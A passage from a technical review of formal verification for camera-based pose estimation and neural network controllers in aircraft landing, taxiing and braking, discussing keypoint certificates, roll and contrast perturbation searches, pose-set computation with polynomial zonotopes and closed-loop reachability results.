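| 2°, 0.8 m, 4 m | 100% | 71.6% | 0% | 89.0% | 20.9% | 0% |
| 1°, 0.4 m, 2 m | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% | 67.9% | 1.9% | 0% |

Mean verification times for the joint method ranged from 9 seconds to about 4 minutes. At the tightest tolerance, only 97 of the 200 clean images had acceptable keypoints, so the 10.3% in the table is 10 of those 97 images.

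These are large gains, but the joint method relies more heavily on the linear step than the box did. The six pose coordinates limit only six combinations of the 46 keypoint coordinates. In the other 40 or more directions, the permitted set extends to the edges of the image, because such errors cancel in the linear model. Bruvik and colleagues use the same division to detect faults. Keypoint errors that look like a change of pose alter the estimate without worsening the fit, while other errors worsen it.

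The cancellation describes small errors well. Large errors change the curvature of G, and so how the solver reacts to further error, and they can make another pose fit better. The 2024 box kept keypoints near their true positions, where the linear model is most reliable. The joint set does not keep them there, and Luo and Liu's version has no safety factor. Their soundness theorem applies to the keypoints, and their sampling checks keypoint limits without running PnP. The improvement from 0% to 99% is therefore progress in verifying keypoints, and it is still unknown how much of it carries over to the pose. One could limit each keypoint's movement in the MILP and bound the curvature within that smaller region.

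### Searching for harmful camera rolls

A single bad image in the perturbation set refutes a certificate. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) search for such images in a complete landing pipeline. Its network, YOLOv8-Pose, detects the runway and its four corners, and PnP computes the aircraft's position from the corners. They trained the network on the second version of LARD and tested 100 random images from that dataset.

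The perturbations are camera roll and contrast. Rolling the camera about its line of sight does not change its position, so every estimate can be compared with the same true position. If the network found the corners correctly in the rolled image, PnP would return the same position with a different orientation. An estimate fails if its error is more than 1,000 m. If the network does not find the runway, the error is set to 5,000 m.

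The study compares three searches. The first, APGD, calculates how the position error changes with the roll angle (the gradient) and moves the angle in the direction that increases the error. APGD needs a derivative of the whole pipeline, so Theau and Ducoffe replace the usual PnP solver with BPnP, a differentiable version. The second search tries random angles. The third, GeoRobust, uses the DIRECT algorithm, which divides the range of angles into pieces, runs the pipeline at the centre of each and subdivides the most promising ones. It needs no derivative and works with any solver.

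Gradient search did no better than random sampling when only roll varied, and worse when contrast varied too. GeoRobust found the most failures at every range of roll from ±2° to ±30°. With roll up to 10° and contrast factors from 0.7 to 1.4, it raised the median error above 1,000 m within 2 seconds per image, while gradient search levelled off at around 500 m. With roll up to 30° and contrast factors from 0.4 to 2.5, GeoRobust found a failure for almost every image.

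Theau and Ducoffe attribute the failure of gradient search to the many local peaks in the error curve, because a search that only climbs stops at the nearest one. This is plausible and fits earlier findings on image classifiers. They exclude the replacement solver as a cause because its median error on the network's keypoints, 238 m, was close to the usual solver's 201 m. But the replacement's mean relative error was 58.6%, so it sometimes fails badly, and its gradients may be least reliable in the cases an attack is meant to find. Gradients also have little advantage over trying closely spaced values when only one or two quantities vary.

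A search that finds no failures does not prove that a pipeline is robust, because the pipeline may fail at angles the search did not try. Suppose it fails only in a band 0.1° wide within a range of ±15°. A hundred random angles would find this band with a probability of 28%. Theau and Ducoffe measured how much roll each search needed to make 90% of images fail at different distances from the runway. At most distances, gradient search reached the experimental limit of 45° without succeeding, and their paper describes this limit as the boundary of a "guaranteed robustness zone". GeoRobust needed only about 15° at distances under 2,600 m and about 30° further out. Anyone who had run only the gradient search would have declared the pipeline safe at angles where nearly all images fail.

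GeoRobust's failed searches do not provide a guarantee either. The paper reports that ten rounds reduce the remaining search area by over 80% and calls the discarded regions mathematically safe. In its standard form, DIRECT would first divide a range of ±15° into three equal pieces and test −10°, 0° and 10°. If the errors there were 300 m, 200 m and 400 m, it would next subdivide only the piece around 10°. The other two thirds of the range would no longer count as remaining, even though they could contain a 1,500 m error at −3°. DIRECT can return to these pieces later and, under suitable conditions, eventually finds the maximum, but it cannot rule out any part of the range after a finite number of rounds.

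A known limit on how fast the error can change would turn the same calculations into a proof. For example, if the error changed by at most 100 m per degree, the ±15° range could be divided into 30 pieces of 1°. If the error were at most 900 m at the centre of every piece, it could not exceed 950 m anywhere in the range, because no angle is more than 0.5° from a centre. Theau and Ducoffe argue that such a limit exists as long as the network keeps selecting the same detection and the corners do not reach a configuration that PnP cannot solve reliably. They do not calculate the limit, and the first condition fails when the network loses the detection, which makes the error jump to 5,000 m.

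A successful search is conclusive for the pipeline and images it used. If the position error at a roll of 7.3° exceeds the tolerance, no certificate for that image and tolerance can be valid over ±10°, whatever method produced it. An attack found through BPnP must first be repeated with the solver used on the aircraft. The type of failure also matters, because a missing estimate does not contradict a certificate that limits only the error of the estimates given. The published failure rates combine missing estimates with excessive position errors. At 500 m, the runway's near edge would have to appear at a third of its true width to produce a distance error of 1,000 m. Many of the failures at short range may therefore be lost detections or solver breakdowns, which could be detected on board more easily than a plausible but wrong position.

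## Computing every pose that could have produced the image

The keypoint methods compute one pose and then bound its error, and their guarantees are weakest at the step from pixels to metres. Ladner and colleagues instead start with every pose the camera could have, calculate what it would see from each, and discard the poses that do not fit the picture. The remaining poses give the containment guarantee. The picture is black and white, and a pixel is on if the target, a flat object of known shape, touches any part of it.

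An offline stage divides the pose space into boxes, each defined by six coordinate ranges, and calculates which images each box can produce. When an image arrives, an online stage rules out most of the boxes and shrinks the rest.

### Sets that remember a shared angle

To find where a corner of the target can appear, the program has to put ranges rather than numbers into the pinhole equation. The rotation contains products of the sines and cosines of three angles. Plain interval arithmetic treats these terms as independent even though they share the same angles, and the same problem made the bounds too loose in the brightness example. Ladner and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, a set representation that keeps track of shared quantities.

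Their worked example is an angle θ between 30° and 90°, or θ = 60° + 30°·α with α between −1 and 1. They fit a straight line to the sine and another to the cosine, and add a term for the largest gap between line and curve:

sin θ = 0.806 + 0.254α + 0.060β₁
cos θ = 0.463 − 0.440α + 0.037β₂

The factors β₁ and β₂ also range from −1 to 1. Every pair (sin θ, cos θ) has this form for some choice of the three factors. Because both lines contain the same α, a large sine comes with a small cosine. The set is a narrow hexagon with an area of 0.153. The smallest upright rectangle around the same arc has an area of 0.433 and includes the point (1, 0.87), which no angle produces.

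This hexagon is an ordinary zonotope, a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors. Multiplying the sine of one angle by the cosine of another creates terms such as α₁α₂, which an ordinary zonotope cannot hold. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, allow any products and powers of the shared factors. One of their examples is the set of points

x = 4 + 2α₁ + α₂ + 2α₁³α₂ + β₁
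y = 4 + 2α₂ + 2α₁³α₂

When α₁ is −1, y is always 4, and when α₁ is 1, y runs from 0 to 8. The set contains the points (0, 4) and (2, 0) but not their midpoint, (1, 2). A box or an ordinary zonotope is convex, so it would have to include the midpoint too. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are exact, so only functions such as sine or division by depth need a fitted line and an error term.

### From a box of poses to an image

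For each box, the offline stage bounds the sines and cosines, multiplies the rotation matrices, adds the translation and divides by depth. This gives a small region of the image for each corner of the target. The program then encloses each polygon of the target by moving straight lines inwards from several directions until they touch the corner regions. It does not compute the hull as a polynomial zonotope because, even for a square and a diamond, the result has 33 nonlinear terms and is much too large.

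Finally, the program turns on every pixel that the enclosing shape touches. If any pose in the box would turn on a pixel, that pixel is on in the enclosing image.

The program makes the boxes by repeatedly splitting the pose space. It starts with the whole space as one box and compares the error terms with the linear terms in the corner regions. If the errors are too large, it splits the box along the coordinates that matter most and repeats the test. This produced 5,979 boxes for the most detailed landing target. If all six axes were cut equally, that would be only about four pieces per axis, so the boxes are large and the online stage has to supply most of the precision.

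### Ruling out and shrinking boxes

The online stage first discards any box whose enclosing image leaves out an on pixel in the camera image. Boxes that place the camera very close to the target pass this check too easily, because the target could fill almost the whole picture. A second check therefore requires some on pixels in the region of every corner.

The first check in the published algorithm discards a box if any "on" pixel lies outside its enclosing image, which is right only for a noise-free image. With noise, a single stray pixel far from the target would rule out the box that contains the true pose. If up to τ pixels may be wrong, a sound check discards a box only when more than τ "on" pixels lie outside its enclosing image.

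The surviving boxes then shrink. This works because the factors α that describe the box also appear in the formulas for the corner regions, so a limit on where a corner lies is also a limit on the pose. Write the position of a corner as o + Gα + e, where e collects all error terms, and suppose the image shows that the corner lies in a polygon given by Ay ≤ b. Then

AGα ≤ b − Ao + (the largest possible size of Ae).

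These limits on α are linear, and α must satisfy the limits from all corners at once. Ladner and colleagues take this step from neural network verification, where it encloses the set of inputs that could have led to a given output (the preimage).

A small case shows the effect. A camera with a focal length of 533 pixels faces a sign with two corners 30 cm apart. The centre of the sign is 5 cm to the right and 1 m away, but the program knows only that the offset is between 0 and 10 cm and the distance between 0.95 and 1.05 m. With α₁ for the offset and α₂ for the distance, the horizontal positions of the corners, counted from the image centre, are

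right: 106.7 + 26.7α₁ − 5.3α₂, with an error of up to 1.7 pixels
left: −53.3 + 26.7α₁ + 2.7α₂, with an error of up to 1.7 pixels.

The right corner appears in the pixel from 106 to 107 and the left corner in the pixel from −54 to −53. Allowing for the errors, both 26.7α₁ − 5.3α₂ and 26.7α₁ + 2.7α₂ must lie between −2.4 and 2.0. Subtracting one expression from the other limits α₂ to ±0.55, so the distance is between 0.97 and 1.03 m. Adding the first expression to twice the second puts the offset between 4.6 and 5.4 cm. The offset range shrinks from 10 cm to 0.8 cm, but the distance range only from 10 cm to 5.5 cm. Ladner and colleagues' sets for the landing images accordingly look like cones.

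The size of the starting box also affects the result. In a 20 by 20 cm box around an offset of zero, the error terms reach almost 7 pixels, and the same two pixels narrow the distance range only to about 19 cm. The offline stage therefore splits boxes with large errors.

### Which pixels could hold a corner

Slightly different poses produce the same image with the corner in different pixels, so the image does not show exactly which pixel holds each corner, although the example assumed it did. Ladner and colleagues call the pixels that could hold the corner witness pixels. The safe default is to keep every on pixel in the corner's region.

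The program can choose witness pixels better when a corner's region overlaps no other part of the target. Because the polygon is convex, the corner must lie on the outer boundary of the on pixels, so the program can drop those further in. In noise-free images, it can also use the fact that the target's edge passes through every boundary pixel. For example, a boundary pixel with only one on neighbour must contain the corner. In tests with simulated images, about three or four witness pixels remained on average.

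Because of noise, up to τ of the outermost pixels may be false, so the program keeps the τ outermost pixels and the boundary of the rest. In the experiment with real images, τ was 3,072, so the rule could remove pixels from a corner region only if it had more than 3,072 pixels that were on. At a noise level of 1%, a region 180 pixels square contains only about 320 noisy pixels, plus those of the sign itself, so the rule probably removed nothing from the raw images.

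### The theorem and its conditions

The containment theorem applies to a known target, a known camera and a set of boxes that together cover the pose space. If the true pose lies in that space and produced the image, the union of the shrunken boxes contains the true pose. No step of the construction can remove it, because the enclosing images are never too small, the limits on α allow for every error, and the witness pixels include the one that holds the corner. The proof does not depend on training data.

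Noise adds two conditions. At most τ pixels may be wrong, and no pixel along the target's edges may be dark. Dark pixels inside the outline do no harm because the method uses only lit pixels.

The condition on the pose space is easy to overlook. For the landing images, two of the three angles range only from −5° to 5°. An aircraft flying at 140 knots in a 20-knot crosswind has to point its nose about 8° into the wind to stay on course, which puts a camera fixed to the fuselage outside this range. The method might then return an empty set, which at least proves that some condition has failed, but it might also return a non-empty set that excludes the true pose, without warning the user.

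The target's size matters as much as its shape. A sign 10% larger than the program assumes looks the same from 10% farther away. Ladner and colleagues can account for uncertainty in the target's size and the camera's focal length by giving these quantities ranges too. The resulting pose sets are still sound, but larger.

### Landing images and a vehicle sign

The first experiment simulates a camera facing a runway during landing, with 200 by 200 pixels and a focal length of 250 pixels. The pose space covers 100 m sideways, 200 m vertically in the camera's frame and 300 m in depth (the paper gives no unit, but metres fit a landing). One angle ranges from 0° to 90°, and the other two have the ±5° limits above. Ladner and colleagues drew 100 random poses and produced images for three targets: the runway number 30, the letter R and a group of stripes. The volumes are percentages of the pose space.

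| | Number 30 | Letter R | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline time | 1.86 h | 0.53 h | 0.17 h |
| Boxes | 5,979 | 3,966 | 1,405 |
| Boxes left after the checks | 41.6 ± 9.3 | 28.5 ± 6.9 | 30.8 ± 7.2 |
| Online time, checks only | 0.23 ± 0.08 s | 0.12 ± 0.04 s | 0.05 ± 0.02 s |
| Online time, full method | 2.81 ± 1.02 s | 2.10 ± 0.82 s | 2.10 ± 0.78 s |
| Volume, checks only | 1.29 ± 0.33% | 4.28 ± 1.24% | 4.82 ± 1.24% |
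| Volume, full method | 0.16 ± 0.41% | 0.30 ± 0.97% | 0.64 ± 1.71% |

Every set contained the true pose. Shrinking the boxes reduced the average volume by a factor of 8 to 14. The paper calls the extra computing time small, but by its own figures the full method takes 12 to 42 times as long as the checks alone. Its conclusion gives the total time as "just over a second", but among the landing tests, only the one with the coarsest images, 100 by 100 pixels, came close, at 1.47 seconds. With 500 by 500 pixels, the average was 4.50 seconds, although the number of boxes left after the checks hardly changed. All tests ran in MATLAB on a laptop processor, so a faster implementation is plausible.

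In the second experiment, an event camera recorded 138 images of the triangular sign that marks slow-moving vehicles. A motion-capture system measured the true poses. The camera had a resolution of 640 by 480 pixels. The pose space covered 1 m in each direction, at distances from 0.5 to 1.5 m, with angles of up to ±5° about two axes and ±15° about the third. Splitting this space produced only 666 boxes. Ladner and colleagues set τ to 1% of the pixels, a limit they chose from the test images.

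The sets again contained the true pose for every image. They averaged 5.54% of the pose space on the raw images and 1.17% after basic denoising. Both figures are larger than for the simulated runway, despite the higher resolution and much shorter distances. Noise is probably the main reason, although the percentages are not directly comparable because the pose spaces differ.

### What a small volume means in six dimensions

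A box with 0.16% of the original volume can still span a wide range in each of its six dimensions. Keeping half of each range leaves (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, of the volume. If all six ranges shrink by the same factor, the fraction of each range that remains is the sixth root of the fraction of the volume that remains.

| Experiment | Average volume | Share of each range |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, number 30 | 0.16% | 34% |
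| Landing, letter R | 0.30% | 38% |
| Landing, stripes | 0.64% | 43% |
| Sign, denoised | 1.17% | 48% |
| Sign, raw | 5.54% | 62% |

For the number 30, 34% of each range is 34 m sideways, 68 m vertically, 103 m in depth and 31° in the widest angle, which is too much uncertainty for any pilot to land with. For the raw sign images, the position would be uncertain by 62 cm in each direction, at a typical distance of 1 m.

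Real sets do not shrink evenly, so their bounds along the coordinates that matter could be much tighter or looser than this. A set that spans the full 300 m in depth and 28% of the range in every other coordinate also has a volume of 0.16%. The cone shapes suggest that depth is the worst coordinate, particularly far from the runway, where Ladner and colleagues note that many images look alike. The paper and its appendix report no bounds for single coordinates.

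Such bounds would be easy to compute. Each shrunken box is defined by linear limits on α, so a linear program can find the smallest or largest value of any coordinate in it. Bounding all six coordinates takes twelve programs per box, or about 500 small programs for the 42 boxes that typically remain for the number 30. *Object Pose Estimation With Statistical Guarantees* gives separate worst-case errors for rotation and translation, which a user who has to keep clear of an obstacle can use.

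The landing figures are somewhat uncertain because the caption of the results table refers to a certified "position" estimate. If the volumes covered only the three position coordinates, 0.16% would leave 12% of each range, or 12 m, 23 m and 35 m. The volumes probably cover all six coordinates, since the text defines the set that way. The difference is large enough that the paper should have specified which it meant.

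A few of the sets are also much larger than the average. For the number 30, the spread of 0.41% is more than twice the average of 0.16%. If the spread is a standard deviation, at least one of the 100 sets must have had a volume of at least 1.2%, since the average of the squares cannot exceed the largest value times the average. For the stripes, the same calculation gives at least 5.2%. Most images must then have produced smaller sets than the average, but a safety argument depends on the largest sets.

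### Edges that the camera does not see

Ladner and colleagues justify the condition on edges by the sensitivity of event cameras. A pixel reports a change in brightness, called an event, only when the change exceeds a threshold. *Event-based Vision* (2019), the survey they cite, gives typical thresholds of 10% to 50%. The survey also shows an exception, which is that an edge moving along its own direction in the image produces no events because the brightness at each pixel stays the same. *Event-based Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2023) describes such an edge as invisible in the event data.

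A landing comes close to this exception. When a camera moves parallel to a straight line, the line stays where it is in the image, so in level flight along a runway the long sides of the painted stripes would trigger no events except at their ends. During a descent they move in the image, but slowly. The simulated landing images could not show this problem because they contain the whole target as a filled shape.

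Edges can also disappear by chance. *Event Probability Mask (EPM) and Event Denoising Convolutional Neural Network (EDnCNN)* (2020) lists "holes", real changes that trigger no event, among the four main types of random noise in these cameras. *Event Camera Meets Mobile Embodied Perception* (2025) explains that a lower threshold produces fewer holes but more false events, while a higher one misses subtle changes. According to *Event-based Vision*, researchers are far from a model that predicts this noise under arbitrary lighting. The condition on edges was therefore observed with one camera in one laboratory, and it would have to be established again for an aircraft at dusk.

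A few lost pixels can break the guarantee. Suppose that in the small example the last six pixels before the right corner stay dark, so that the outermost on pixel runs from 100 to 101. The sign appears narrower, and the same calculation now gives a distance of at least 1.01 m, which excludes the true distance of 1.00 m. One could repair this by also declaring a limit on the gap between the true corner and the nearest on pixel. If the limit is six pixels, the program can widen each witness pixel by six before it computes the limits on α, but this would enlarge the sets considerably.

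### Whether denoising keeps the guarantee

Denoising made the pose sets for the sign almost five times smaller, but the theorem does not cover the denoising filter. Like the raw image, the denoised image must have no missing edge pixels.

Many filters do not ensure this. *Noise2Image* (2024) describes the common background activity filter, which keeps an event only if a nearby pixel produced another one shortly before. This filter can remove the first events of a moving edge, as well as events at a corner, which has fewer neighbours than the middle of an edge. In *A Noise Filter for Dynamic Vision Sensors using Self-adjusting Threshold* (2020), one of the comparison filters kept only about half of the real events.

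A simpler filter that turns off a pixel only if all eight pixels around it are off would be safe. If the raw image shows the target's edges without gaps, every edge pixel has a neighbour that is on, so the filter cannot remove it. The filter would still be effective, because when 1% of pixels are noisy and scattered at random, about 92% of the noisy pixels have no noisy neighbour. The original τ would remain valid, since the filter adds no pixels, but lowering τ would need further justification because clustered noise survives. If Ladner and colleagues' denoising works like this, their average of 1.17% has the same guarantee as the raw result. Otherwise, the denoised result shows only that the sets contained the true pose in 138 images.

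### Finding the target in a real scene

The method assumes that the target is in view and that everything else in the image is noise. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this and name bad weather, tampering with the target and scenes with several objects as open problems. A moving event camera also records kerbs, lights, vehicles and other markings. One kerb line 600 pixels long and 2 pixels wide would use up 1,200 of the 3,072 pixels that τ allows.

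If a detector first crops the image to the target, the guarantee depends on the detector, which could cut off a corner of the target or select a similar marking on a neighbouring taxiway. A certificate for the whole system would have to include either a proof that the detector crops correctly or a set of poses that allows for every marking it might have confused with the target.

Several targets would help if the program can tell them apart and has the distances between them. Each target gives its own cone of possible poses, and the true pose must lie in all of them. Two cones that point in different directions have a small intersection, which would reduce the uncertainty in depth, the dimension that a single target constrains least.

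The full method takes 2.1 to 2.8 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 70 m/s travels about 150 to 200 m, so the resulting set describes where the aircraft was when the image was taken. Ladner and colleagues suggest using the method in a set-based observer, which moves the set of possible states forward according to the aircraft's dynamics and intersects it with the set from the next image. This can also narrow the set of possible poses, and the intersection still contains the true pose if the bounds on the aircraft's motion are sound.

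## From one estimate to a whole approach

During a landing, the camera supplies hundreds of estimates, and each one influences where the aircraft is when the camera takes the next picture. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. A bound on the error of single estimates limits the aircraft's path only if the bound holds at every position the aircraft can reach and the controller removes old errors faster than new ones build up.

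### A vehicle with a biased estimate

Consider a vehicle that should follow a straight line. Its distance from the line is e, and its camera reports e + b, where the error b is at most β in either direction. In each step, the controller moves the vehicle back by k times the reported distance:

e′ = e − k(e + b) = (1 − k)e − kb

Each step multiplies the old distance by |1 − k| and adds at most kβ. If |1 − k| is less than 1, the distance cannot settle above kβ/(1 − |1 − k|). Otherwise it has no upper bound. The table assumes β = 0.5 m and a vehicle that starts on the line.

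| k | Worst distance after 10 steps | After 20 steps | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 1.5 | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2.0 | 10 m | 20 m | none |
| 2.2 | 29 m | 205 m | none |

With localisation guaranteed accurate to within half a metre, a vehicle may therefore stay within half a metre of its line or leave the road.

Suppose the proof of accuracy applies only to camera positions within 1 m of the line. With k = 0.5, a vehicle 1 m away is at most 0.75 m away after the next step, so it never leaves the region that the proof covers. With k = 1.5, it can be 1.25 m away, where nothing limits the estimate's error. This argument needs either an accuracy guarantee over a whole region of poses, like the one Santa Cruz and colleagues define for a known target, or pose sets that always contain the true pose. A stability certificate for one image does not help, because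 the next image is taken from a different place. A guarantee that holds with some probability for each image also weakens quickly over a sequence. If each estimate is within β with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that 200 consecutive estimates are within β is 13%.

The worst-case bound can be very pessimistic. With k = 1.5, the vehicle reaches 1.5 m from the line only if the error changes sign at every step. If the estimator instead always reads half a metre too far to the right, the vehicle settles half a metre from the line. A network's error depends on the image, and the image depends on the vehicle's position, so many of the error sequences allowed by the simple bound can never occur. To exclude them, a verifier needs a model of what the camera sees from each position.

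### A landing controller with a geometric camera model

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, derived such a model from the pinhole equation. They represented the runway as two lines, 3,000 m long and 40 m apart, which the camera model projects onto a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. The controller, a ReLU network with two layers of 128 units, converts this image directly into a pitch rate without estimating a pose. They wrote the camera model as a second ReLU network with fixed weights and joined it to the controller so that existing verifiers could analyse the two together.

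The pinhole equation divides by depth, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. The aircraft's state is therefore described by where the two ends of a runway line appear in the image, which puts the division outside the network. The line passes through a pixel if it crosses one of the pixel's four sides, and this depends only on whether certain pairs of numbers have the same sign. Two numbers a and b have the same sign if |a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0. For 3 and 1 the expression is 0, and for 3 and −1 it is −2. ReLU units can compute this expression because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The full test takes 68 units per pixel for each line, or 17,408 per line for the whole image.

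This network cannot produce exactly the same images as the pinhole model, although the paper states that it does. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, whereas a black-and-white pixel jumps from 0 to 1 when the line reaches it. Close to these jumps, the camera network must output intermediate values that never occur in the real image, and the paper gives no bound on their effect.

To follow the aircraft over time, Santa Cruz and Shoukry cut the state space into 16³ (4,096) cubes. They link one cube to another if the aircraft can get from the first to the second in a 0.1-second step. For each cube, they compute the step from its centre and then widen the result to allow for other starting points and other commands. How much the command varies within a cube is hard to compute, so they first find the largest variation, 1.1, at which the linked cubes still satisfy the safety property.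 A network verifier then only has to confirm that, in each cube, the command stays within 1.1 of its value at the centre.

Building and checking the links took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds, depending on the variation allowed. The network verifier averaged 76 seconds per cube, so all 4,096 would take about 86 hours. The paper reports that the network satisfied the property, but it gives verification times only for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500.

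The property is modest. It only requires that the aircraft never enter a region around an altitude of 200 m, a distance of 800 m and a pitch of one radian (57°), and no landing aircraft should come near that pitch. The check also covers only 20 steps, which is two seconds of flight, or 50 m at the assumed speed of 25 m/s. Santa Cruz and Shoukry state more useful properties, such as touching down with level pitch before the runway ends, but report no proof of them. Their camera model has no image noise, and their aircraft always points at the runway and flies at constant speed.

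### Images built from separately moving objects

A single camera formula cannot describe a picture in which several objects move in different ways. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) splits the image into objects and bounds each one separately. One of its examples is Acrobot, a simulated pendulum with two linked arms. The first arm rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates and also moves with the end of the first.

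For a given range of states, the method computes the range of each object's rotation and shift. DeepG, an existing tool, then computes linear bounds on each of the object's pixels, like those in the homography study. It does the same for the object's mask, which is the share of each pixel that the object covers. The method then combines the objects into one image. If a white arm (brightness 1) covers a share m of a pixel whose background has brightness 0.2, the pixel's brightness is m + 0.2(1 − m). When m lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the brightness lies between 0.68 and 0.84.

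A network verifier uses the limits on the combined image to compute the range of commands the controller could output. The equations of motion turn that range into a box of possible next states, and the next step starts from this box.

Estornell and colleagues state that these boxes contain every state the system can reach. This assumes that the scene contains only the listed objects and that they move as described. Even in a simulator, rotating a stored picture of an arm produces slightly different edge pixels from redrawing it, so the controller's images must come from the same process that the verifier bounds. Estornell and colleagues say that real cameras would need further guarantees.

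They tested controllers for Acrobot and two other standard simulations, a cart that balances a pole and a single pendulum, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Computing the image bounds for Acrobot took 2.3 seconds at 10 by 10 pixels and 26 seconds at 100 by 100, so the time grew much more slowly than the number of pixels. The boxes were useful for several steps but became looser with each one, especially for Acrobot's second arm. Acrobot's bounds also loosened faster at the highest resolution. The resolution may not be the cause, because each image size had its own controller and some controllers may produce more erratic motion than others. They compared the boxes with sampled states but did not prove a safety property.

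### Taxiing on generated images

Geometric models represent worn paint, shadows and trees poorly. A generator that learns from pictures can reproduce some of this variation, but it lacks the formula that links a geometric model to the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used such a generator to verify a controller that taxis an aircraft at 5 m/s using a camera on its wing.

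The aircraft's state is its sideways position p and its heading error θ. A network estimates both from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. To replace the camera, Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images they collected from a flight simulator on a 200 m stretch of one runway. In a GAN, an image generator learns to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as originals. The generator takes the aircraft's state and two latent variables, which are numbers that account for differences between images at the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Joining the generator to the controller reduces the inputs from 128 pixel values to four numbers, few enough for the verifier to divide the state space into cells.

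Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre for every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges of its inputs. The proof does not cover a puddle, a skid mark or another runway unless the generator can produce matching images. Its coverage also depends on the latent range. Training drew each latent variable from −1 to 1, but the published benchmark covers only −0.8 to 0.8, which is 64% of the area. The generator can also produce images that no camera would take, which makes the proof harder but does not invalidate it.

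To measure the gap, Katz and colleagues search for the generated image closest to each training image at the same state. If every real image were within a distance r of a generated one, verifying the controller on all generated images with added pixel changes of up to r would extend the proof to real images. However, the distances are measured only for images in the dataset, so they do not establish such an r for all images the aircraft will meet.

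### How the bounds grow from step to step

A long path is hard to verify even with a perfect image model, because the bounds loosen at every step. Suppose the vehicle from the start of this section has k = 0.5, an exact estimate, and a starting distance anywhere from 0 to 1 m. After one step, the true range is 0 to 0.5 m. A verifier that bounds the correction separately finds a range of 0 to 0.5 m for it, subtracts that from the starting range, and gets −0.5 to 1 m. The true range halves at every step, while the computed range grows by half. After ten steps, the true range is 1 mm wide and the computed range is 58 m wide, even though the controller is stable.

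Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this one-step error and distinguish it from multi-step error, which comes from rounding each result up to whole cells of a grid. In their car-braking test, a cell is 0.6 m long and 0.3 m/s high, and a control step lasts 0.05 seconds. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 cm per step, but if it started near the edge of its cell, it may now be in the next one. The verifier then has to assume that the car could be anywhere in that cell, including at the far end. Braking does not prevent this, because a single step may reduce the speed by less than the height of a cell, and rounding cancels the reduction. In the analysis, a nearly stationary car 60 m from an obstacle therefore moves forward one cell at a time until it hits the obstacle.

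Cai and colleagues reduce the one-step error by adding the equations of motion to the network, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly and keeps its connection to the current one. To reduce the rounding, they unroll the loop, joining two or three control steps into one larger network and rounding only at the end. The table gives the results for the taxiing aircraft on a grid of 128 by 128 cells.

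| Reachable cells | Earlier method | One step, connection kept | Two steps joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a single cell, after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| From the full starting region, in the long run | 661 | 383 | 240 |

For the car, the one-step version proved none of the 10,000 cells safe. Joining two steps proved 384 safe, and joining three proved 2,669. Simulation found a collision in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Joining more steps would have made the network too large to verify.

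Running the controller 5 times per second instead of 20 reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car then moves further between roundings. It also made the car slightly less safe, with simulation finding collisions in 4.4% more cells. A designer who chose the control rate by the number of proven cells would therefore pick the less safe controller.

### Models with one image per state

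Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, blame the latent variables for much of the looseness. Since these variables have no physical meaning, nobody knows which range is realistic, and a cautious range makes the verifier consider images that the camera would never produce. Geng and colleagues remove the variables, so their generator returns exactly one image for each state. Its training gives more weight to the pixels that affect the controller and penalises images that lead the controller to a different command than the real image would.

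In four simulated tasks of 20 steps each, the bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. The generator also matched the simulated camera more closely in three tasks, where the vehicle's path differed from the one with real images by 0.8% or less of the state range. In the braking task, which has the most realistic scenes, the difference was 4.45%, compared with 5.26% for the GAN. The narrower bounds come from a model with one image per state, which cannot represent a change in lighting.

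Geng and colleagues also measured the sources of the remaining looseness. On average, the image generator and the controller accounted for 67% to 78% of it, depending on the task, and the equations of motion for the rest. The generator and controller's share grew with the size of the starting region, so splitting large regions should help most. Geng and colleagues choose the split by simulating the centres of the two halves and comparing the resulting commands. For the cart with the pole, this often means splitting by the cart's speed, which can't be seen in a single image but changes all the later ones. This method reduced the undecided part of the starting region from 21.9% to 8.2% in the same computing time. In a braking task with four varying quantities, 56% of the region remained undecided.

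### The braking test, nearly complete

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps latent variables but gives them a physical meaning. In its colour model of the braking scene, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. A proof therefore covers a stated range of lighting, but not rain. It also allows the sun to jump from the horizon to the zenith between two images, which makes the proof harder than necessary.

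They combine several methods for the verification. They first use random simulation to search for collisions. Computing bounds forwards from the start, with repeated splitting, settles some of the remaining cells, and unrolling can settle others. For the rest, they stop the forward calculation part-way and work backwards from the obstacle to compute which states could still hit it in the time left. If the forward and backward sets do not overlap, the cell is safe, and neither calculation has to cover the full 11.9 seconds.

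| Image model and method | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

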